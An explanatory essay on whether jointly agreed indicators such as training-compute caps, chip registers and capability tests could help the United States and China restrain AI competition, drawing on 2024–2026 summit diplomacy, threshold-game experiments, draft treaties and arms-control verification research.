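# Can jointly agreed indicators coordinate rival states on AI development?

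## What an agreed indicator is and what the AI powers have agreed so far

Rival governments have sometimes agreed on what to count. The United States and the Soviet Union counted missile launchers, the parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change report tonnes of greenhouse gas, and nearly every government reports how many of its children attend school. Each of these counts is an indicator, meaning a quantity that is defined and measured in a fixed way and stands in for something governments care about. An indicator is jointly agreed if the governments it covers have accepted its definition, unlike a ranking that an outside body imposes on them. Whether a jointly agreed indicator could help the United States and China manage their competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is an open question, and the two have not announced one.

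Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping came close to discussing agreed indicators on 19 November 2026, when they met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC that both of them thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports a Fox News interview from the same day, in which Trump said that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. It also reports the Chinese embassy's account of the meeting, in which Xi calls for closer communication and for keeping AI under human control. That account contains no specific new rules. As far as is publicly known, the only basis for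 saying the two leaders agreed on guardrails is Trump's description of their conversation.

### The parts of an indicator

Two households sharing a well can illustrate most of the terms that two governments need. Suppose the well refills by about 1,000 litres a day, and both families want water left in September. They fit a meter to each pump and agree to use litres pumped per day as their indicator. Each family pumped 450 litres a day last summer, so 450 is their baseline, the starting value from which they measure change. They choose 500 litres as a threshold, a value at which an obligation begins, and agree in writing that a family that goes over it will stop watering its garden for a week. A threshold with a stated action attached is called a trigger.

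One family waters its goats by bucket, so no meter records the water they drink. The households agree on a counting rule, a convention for turning real objects into a number. They count each goat as using eight litres a day, however much it drinks.

Every Sunday each family writes its meter reading on a slate beside the well. This is a declaration, a party's own statement of its figures to the others. If neighbours are allowed to read the meter themselves, they can verify the declaration, which means checking it without relying on the word of the family that made it.

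The arrangement can go wrong through gaming or politicisation. Gaming means improving the number without improving the thing it stands for, or while making that thing worse. For example, a family might run a hose around its meter, so that the reading falls while the well empties faster. Politicisation means choosing, reading or publishing an indicator to serve one party's interest rather than to describe what is happening. The family with the bigger garden might insist that the fair measure is litres per square metre of land, which makes its water use look better without changing it. Politicisation often happens before anyone has taken a reading.

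### Three jobs, and two kinds of problem

People can use an indicator to inform themselves, to compare parties with one another, or to trigger action. Each use demands much more of the number than the last, and a number that is good enough to inform can be useless as a trigger. A rough reading helps a family decide whether to do the washing today, even if the neighbour publishes nothing. Comparison requires both meters to count the same thing in the same way, and the risk of embarrassment gives people a motive to shade the figures. With a trigger, small errors can have serious consequences. If the limit is 500 litres, a family with a reading of 510 can't water its garden for a week, while a family with a reading of 490 faces no restriction. People will then argue over those 20 litres and whether the meter is accurate to within 20 litres.

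How much an agreed indicator can help also depends on why the parties need it. Two drivers who meet on a country road face what game theorists call a coordination problem. Both want to keep to the same convention, left or right, and neither gains by breaking it. A road sign is enough, because they only need common knowledge of the rule, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two families sharing the well in a drought face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more water by pumping secretly at night while the other holds back, and has even less reason to hold back if it suspects the other of pumping. If both pump, the well runs dry, which both like less than joint restraint. A meter helps the families only if it shows cheating in time and the cheat loses something as a result.

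Competition in AI has elements of both. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to mistake the other's malfunctioning software for a deliberate attack, and in that respect they are like the drivers. Each may also believe that it gains by building more powerful systems while the other holds back, as in the example of the well. American officials have described the competition in both ways, sometimes within one interview.

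### The record from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on risks but issued no joint statement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set out no way to check that either side does so. They could probably agree because the statement covers only one decision, which neither side had much to gain by handing to a machine.

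AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails," he told reporters on the flight home, but he gave few specifics when asked which ones he meant (QOSHE, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi*, 2026). Observers had hoped for a signed text, but none appeared (The Next Web, 2026). At most, the leaders reached an understanding that they would talk. Specialists disagreed about how much that was worth. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US–China technology relations, called the promise of the newly announced consultation channels uncertain. By 21 July, Reuters was reporting plans for an official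 dialogue on AI, according to Asia Times (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first standing arrangements. Trump had played down expectations on the 24th, saying that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). According to China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two sides continue a dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Late on the night of the 25th, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

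The two governments used different names for the dialogue and channel they had set up. The American fact sheet, as summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it respected Trump's choice of words and attached importance to it, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported.

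The difference in wording may be harmless, because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so both texts probably cover the same systems. But researchers generally reserve the word for machines far more capable than people, and a lawyer could one day cite that narrower meaning to argue that an obligation doesn't apply. Two governments cannot count the same systems until they agree which systems to include. The two governments also have not published what would count as a reportable incident.

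On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report. Yet by 23 October officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit, as The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported from unnamed sources. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, gave a speech on 10 November that presented the dialogue as a guard against misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange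 is the closest thing to shared measurement on the diplomatic agenda, but it would still fall well short of an agreed indicator, because two laboratories can explain to each other how they test without adopting the same test or revealing any scores.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The two leaders' public positions still differed in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

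The summit's most definite result on AI became public a day later, when Bessent gave an interview to CNBC on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also a Reuters report. His description of the agreement narrowed as he spoke. He began with "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and ended with the launch of major operations. An air-defence system that picks its own targets would break the broadest version but might be allowed under the narrowest. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and he argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

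It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as pending, and said that who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert had not been stated publicly. The reports from Shenzhen by AsiaOne, BigGo Finance and News Made Clear describe the leaders' meeting but mention no separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

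### What there would be to count

Two and a half years of diplomacy have produced meetings, a communication channel and some principles about human control, but no agreed quantity. Proposals for one usually start from three terms.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model can be at the frontier one year and ordinary the next without changing. The American government already uses the term in domestic policy. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily submit "covered frontier models" for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, KSL reported.

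Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. It does not include the computing used to run the model after training.

A capability test is a standard set of tasks that measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or answering biology questions. Researchers also call it a benchmark or an evaluation.

### Five questions for any indicator

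Whatever the two governments might choose to count, five questions help to judge it. They apply to the well as much as to AI.

1. Does it track what matters? Litres pumped is a good proxy for the state of the well as long as the refill rate holds. In a dry year both families can stay under 500 litres and still run out. An indicator can be exact and honestly reported and yet have come loose from the thing it stood for.

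2. Can the other side check it? A meter on an outside wall is easy to read and a meter in a locked cellar is not. The promise about military decisions does badly here, since whether an officer really weighed a recommendation before approving it leaves little trace that a foreign government could observe.

3. Can someone move it without changing the thing measured? At the well this is the hose around the meter. An armed force could likewise satisfy a rule on human involvement by having one person approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them.

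4. What does disclosure give away? Daily readings on a slate tell the neighbour about the well, and they also tell any passing burglar which week the family is on holiday. A government that lets a rival check its figures may expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, and the more convincing the check, the greater this cost is likely to be.

5. What follows when it moves? The families wrote their answer down beforehand, a week without watering. Where nobody has done so, a reading over the line only starts an argument about what to do. Timing counts as well. The response window is the time a government has to act after a rival begins to break an agreement in secret, and a reading that arrives after the window has closed can do no more than record the breach.

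## The case that agreed measures can hold rivals to restraint

Optimists about agreed measures hold that the United States and China would both prefer joint restraint to a race. If so, they keep racing partly because they have not agreed where to stop and neither can tell whether the other has stopped. An agreed indicator could set the stopping point and show each side whether the other has reached it. It is harder to show that a government with all this information would still choose not to cheat.

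### A point to settle on

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered how people agree when they cannot talk. He asked a small group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York the next day if they had arranged neither a place nor a time and could not get in touch. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer has much practical advantage over the alternatives, but people chose them because they thought the other person would expect them to. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. He argued that focal points matter in open bargaining too, where two sides that could accept many outcomes often settle on one that stands out.

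Round numbers make useful limits because they stand out. Nothing about the well makes 500 litres better than 487, but a family that asks for 510 has no good reason to refuse when its neighbour asks for 530. Numbers are also harder to reinterpret than words. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for numerical caps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their precedent is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI sets no numerical limit.

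### How a danger line changes the best reply

A focal point shows two governments where to stop, but neither has a reason to stop there if it would gain by continuing. Advocates of agreed limits argue that the danger of continuing provides that reason. In the table below, the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing. The numbers are invented American payoffs, and higher is better. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

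| United States | China | No danger line | Known danger line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | −1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −5 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −4 |

Without a danger line, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is worth one point more either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

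Now suppose that both governments know of a line beyond which disaster costs each of them 5 points, and that either can cross it by racing. If China holds back, racing now gives the United States 4 − 5 = −1, while holding back gives it 3. Self-interest is then enough reason for the United States to hold back, even if it doesn't care what happens to China. Barrett makes this point in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writing that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe."

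Restraint is still not guaranteed. If China races, disaster comes whatever the United States does, and racing as well is slightly better for the United States than holding back (−4 against −5). The two governments are now more like the drivers on the country road, each wanting to do what the other does. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that China will. If the disaster lowered the payoff by only 2 points, that chance would have to be better than even. The worse the disaster, the less confident the United States needs to be that China will hold back, which helps the case for agreements about catastrophic risks in particular.

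Common knowledge gives each state confidence that the other will keep holding back. Suppose American satellites show that China is holding back, and Chinese spies report the same about the United States, but neither government knows what the other has learned. The United States may still fear that China suspects it of running a secret project and is about to race in response, and so may race first. If both governments publish figures in the same units and let each other verify them, the United States knows that China has seen its restraint, and China knows that the United States knows this. Verified figures are evidence only about the past, but they help with the future because each side can see that the other still has a reason to stay below the agreed limit.

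### The tipping-point experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the argument with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They played in groups of ten, for real money, and did not know that the game was related to climate change. Each had €11 to buy poker chips for the group, plus a €20 reserve so that nobody could lose their own money. A player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

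An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players had bought 135 chips in total, a player who bought 14 instead of 15 saved €1 but gave up 5 cents of income and lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. The proposals and pledges were not binding, but all ten players saw them.

When the line was fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and 56% of players bought exactly 15 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg call 15 "the obvious focal point". In each of the two groups that failed, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. In another version of the game, players knew the line but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten of those groups succeeded. Experts disagree widely about how bad an AI disaster would be, but governments may not need to settle that disagreement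 before they can cooperate.

Uncertainty about the line itself had a very different effect. In a third version, a spinning wheel set the line anywhere from 100 to 200 after the players had bought their chips. Buying 200 guaranteed safety and was best for the group. The average group bought 77, too few even for the lowest possible line. Nine of the ten groups made disaster certain, and the tenth reduced the probability of disaster to 93%. When both the line and the loss were uncertain, only three of ten groups reduced the probability at all, the best of them to 80%.

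The failure occurs because buying another chip costs a player more than it returns. Suppose a group has 199 chips and one player is deciding whether to buy the last. It costs €1 and earns that player 5 cents. It also cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to someone who would lose €15 in a disaster. The player ends up 80 cents worse off, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. The last chip would be decisive if the group knew exactly how many it needed, but here the number could be any of a hundred.

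Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold for disaster is compatible with cooperation, and tested the result. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, a player who withholds one chip from a group that is just safe adds 1/R to the probability of disaster. That costs the player €15/R on average and saves 95 cents, so restraint pays only if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. This limit does not depend on the number of players, so having two rivals instead of ten players would not by itself sustain cooperation.

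The experiment had 100 students for each width of range, with these results:

| Where the line could lie | Groups of ten players certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, groups went from partial success to complete failure, much as the formula predicts. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges are identical to those of 2012, so the two studies probably share some data and should not count as fully independent. The pattern is still striking, and it also appears in the players' promises. When the line was vague, most players pledged more than they bought.

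The same thing happens in the payoff table. Suppose nobody knows where the danger line is, and each government that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk of the 5-point disaster. The United States then gains one point by racing and loses half a point on average from the added risk. It should therefore race whatever China does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Restraint would be the better choice only if its own racing added more than 20 percentage points to the risk.

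These experiments are better evidence about how incentives work than about how the US and Chinese governments would behave. The players were students who stood to lose €15, and they played the real game only once. A computer counted their chips, so nobody could hide a shortfall, and players had no way to punish one another. The results also raise a problem for advocates of an AI limit, because nobody can say where the danger line for AI lies.

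### A cautious line in place of the true one

The usual response to uncertainty about where danger begins is to agree on a limit that is almost certainly low enough. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they propose a conservative limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, finds no clear "points of no return" in AI development and similarly advises governments to act early instead of waiting for one to become visible.

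A cautious line settles where to stop, but the Magdeburg students had one and did not keep to it. All of them could see that 200 chips was safe, yet in the game with an uncertain line only 29% proposed it as the target. Questionnaire answers suggest that players thought a lower figure was more credible and so more likely to persuade the others to contribute. Agreeing on 200 would not have changed the cost of the last chip. A government knows that going slightly over a cautious limit will probably not cause a disaster.

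If no natural penalty deters racing, the parties must create one. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If losing trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, joining is in its own interest as long as it expects others to join. In the payoff table, a guaranteed penalty of more than one point for racing would have the same effect, wherever the true danger line was. The reply therefore works only if crossing the cautious line triggers a penalty. The Magdeburg experiments cannot show whether such a trigger would work, because the players had no way to create one.

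*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study that reviews these experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Fear of a danger whose threshold is uncertain may therefore persuade governments to negotiate, even if it cannot make them keep the agreement.

### What the AI proposals would count

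The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most complete set of numbers. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it is safe, which could take decades. Its main indicator is training compute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. Because chips can work at different levels of numerical precision, a developer would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever was higher.

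These limits are low. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. According to the paper, limiting what models can do would be better, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas people can count operations in advance. The paper also predicts that better methods will make each operation more productive over time, so the draft restricts research into them too.

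The second quantity is chips. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. The registration threshold thus supports the training limit, because a cluster small enough to avoid registration could not break that limit quickly.

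Governments would make these declarations to a new technical body, which could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors from the two main rivals, the United States and China, would also be at the site, and both sides would have to approve a monitored run in writing before it began. For suspected violations, the draft provides for inspections at 24 hours' notice, sanctions and, as a last resort, "protective actions" that include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware.

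The treaty's weak point is how it makes decisions. Its executive council would at first consist only of the United States and China and could act only by consensus, so each could block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The text would still allow the other to take protective action on its own evidence. The final penalty would therefore depend on one side's willingness to attack the other's data centres, much as it would without a treaty. The draft would add better information and an advance understanding that a proportionate attack is not aggression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and offer a staged version that begins with transparency.

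Barnett proposes something close to such a first stage. The United States and China would tell each other where their major AI data centres are and share updates on the abilities of AI systems in their laboratories. Each government would compile its own figures. Barnett sets no threshold and attaches no consequence to any figure. The exchange is meant to build enough trust for a later verification system and to help each government judge whether its rival is close to something catastrophically dangerous. In terms of the payoff table, it could raise each side's confidence that the other is holding back, but it would not change the reward for racing.

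The third proposal is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central bargain as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and reveal everything about it except the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

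Under Plan A, rival states would count their chips and audit each other's. *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, says each country would publicly declare its computing power. The chips would go to "white sites" where auditors from the other side could inspect how they were being used, and more auditors would monitor the chip factories. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a member of the team, says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under audit, and China would be similarly confident about American chips.

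The penalty is more mechanical than in the draft treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a plan in which the United States would move nearly all its data centres to Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could stop the chips by withholding the messages. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It comes closer than the other two proposals to recreating the danger line, because a government caught cheating would lose the computing power it needed to win. Forethought warns, however, that a breakdown of the deal could set off a faster burst of AI progress than if there had been no deal.

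Whether a country would still be tempted to cheat depends on what it wants. According to a passage from the scenario, quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project site, a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, so it would not be worth trying. The reader objects that China could gain from signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The threat to the chips partly answers this objection, but only if the cheating is discovered and the other side is willing to carry out the threat.

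Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, has since said in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the first steps towards restraint would not depend on a shared number.

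## The case that rivalry defeats any agreed measure

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but sceptics suspect this is because they avoid making hard promises. If so, the record is weak evidence that rivals can restrain one another. Sceptics also argue that proving restraint can expose a country to attack, that knowing a rival's progress can speed up a race, and that an indicator becomes less informative once governments treat it as a target. These arguments are independent, so an optimist has to answer all of them.

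### Promises that cost little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom respond to what they call the managerial school, scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without the threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or economic and social changes beyond a government's control. To reduce breaches, they recommended consultation, practical help and more openness.

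Downs and his co-authors compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the promises were easy to keep.

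A treaty has great "depth of cooperation" when it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. When one country cheats, the other stops cooperating for a set number of periods. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the example shows that some agreements would benefit both sides and still collapse, because no available punishment is large enough to deter cheating.

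Some of the evidence for this case comes from nuclear arms control. In 1972, the interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles at roughly the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, which fitted both sides' existing plans. A precise limit can therefore coexist with a fast arms race. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals likewise came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

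The best reply is that deep agreements exist. Downs and his co-authors concede that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, looks deeper than SALT. So does the START treaty, which cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. They answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so comparing these treaties with earlier Soviet plans makes them look more demanding than they were. That answer is more convincing for START, signed in 1991, than for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987.

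The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it is to settle the matter with data. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and that no country built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Optimists credit the treaty with reducing uncertainty and making cheating riskier, but many of the countries that joined may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Statistical studies have reached conflicting results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether such studies can answer the question.

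Another case from Downs and his co-authors suggests what it takes to get states beyond easy promises. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which were expensive but easier to check for than oil in the open ocean. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new indicator worked because governments had paired it with a costly penalty. An AI agreement would need a different kind of penalty, since port authorities have no such power over the United States or China.

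### Inspectors who see too much

A government could show its rival that it is not cheating by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do this, even though arms races are expensive for both sides, because inspections reveal more than whether a country is keeping its word. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

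Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that could arm in secret and another that could respond by attacking or arming as well. A deal between them has to meet two requirements. The chance of detecting secret arming must be high enough to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

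An invented example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the next inspection. Success would leave the cheating state 40 units better off than if the deal collapsed, so trying gains it 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 units on average. Keeping the deal is worth 10 units to the state. It loses those units if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapons, or if the programme fails and inspectors find it. If inspectors have a probability p of finding a failed programme, the average loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8p). Cheating stops being worthwhile when p reaches 62.5%, where this loss equals the 7-unit gain.

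Now suppose that any inspections with more than a 50% chance of catching cheating would also reveal enough about the inspected state's defences to make attacking it worthwhile. Deterring cheating takes at least a 62.5% chance, so no deal is possible, because no level of inspection would both deter cheating and keep the state safe. If a better sensor let inspectors reach 70% before they learned that much, any level between 62.5% and 70% would work.

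In the model, the two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. However great the temptation to cheat, the state could accept as much inspection as necessary without risk. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why rivals fail to limit their weapons.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to that office and to his palaces. But the United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had already placed people in inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in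 2003.

The trade-off also helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could switch to military production and only intrusive inspections could have detected the switch. Britain resisted such inspections for fear of revealing how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that France, which was relying on a British promise of protection, would see the "bareness of the cupboard".

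This evidence shows that the trade-off can block important agreements, but not how often it does. Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" without counting either the agreements or the failed attempts. They report that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure shows how important those rivalries were, but not what share of the arming a deal could have prevented or how many deals failed because of inspections. Spies may also have been less reliable than the warship case implies, since Downs and his co-authors cite research that found the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations.

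Optimists can reply that governments can ease the trade-off between openness and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms itself. The two countries later agreed on narrower inspections for the INF Treaty, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Satellites had already made SALT possible without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral third party that would report only whether a state was complying, although Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust one. War on the Rocks draws on a wider range of historical cases to argue that tension between rivals does not rule out agreement either. Negotiators would still have to balance openness against secrecy.

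The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put American and Chinese inspectors at the same AI training sites. The proposal would need evidence that these inspectors could confirm the size of a training run without learning how to copy the model or attack the site.

### When knowing the score speeds up the race

Even perfectly safe and honest disclosure might do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI and finds that they often take bigger risks when they know more about each other.

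Each team has an ability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losers get 1 − e from a working AI, where e stands for enmity, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

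Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one leads by 0.2 in ability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing a level just below 0.3. The follower would take that gamble, because it would have almost a 30% chance of success and losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.2. At that level, the follower could catch up only by abandoning safety completely, and it would gain nothing by winning. The result is an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

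If each team knows only its own ability, a strong team can expect to be ahead and can afford to be careful. Weak teams gamble, but a weak team wins only if its opponent is weak too. When abilities vary widely, this happens less often than two teams finding themselves close together. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum ability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no abilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
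|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When ability matters a lot (µ = 3), revealing it to rivals roughly doubles the risk. The exception is the bottom row, where ability matters little and the teams care less about losing. In that case, openness is safer than each team knowing only its own ability.

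These results assume that the team with the higher score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its model includes a number m for decisiveness, which is how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. When luck matters a lot, taking a risk with safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so two states that know they are close have less reason to do it. Sharing information can also reassure a state that wrongly believes it is behind. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, sharing information is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and less safe when m is above 6.

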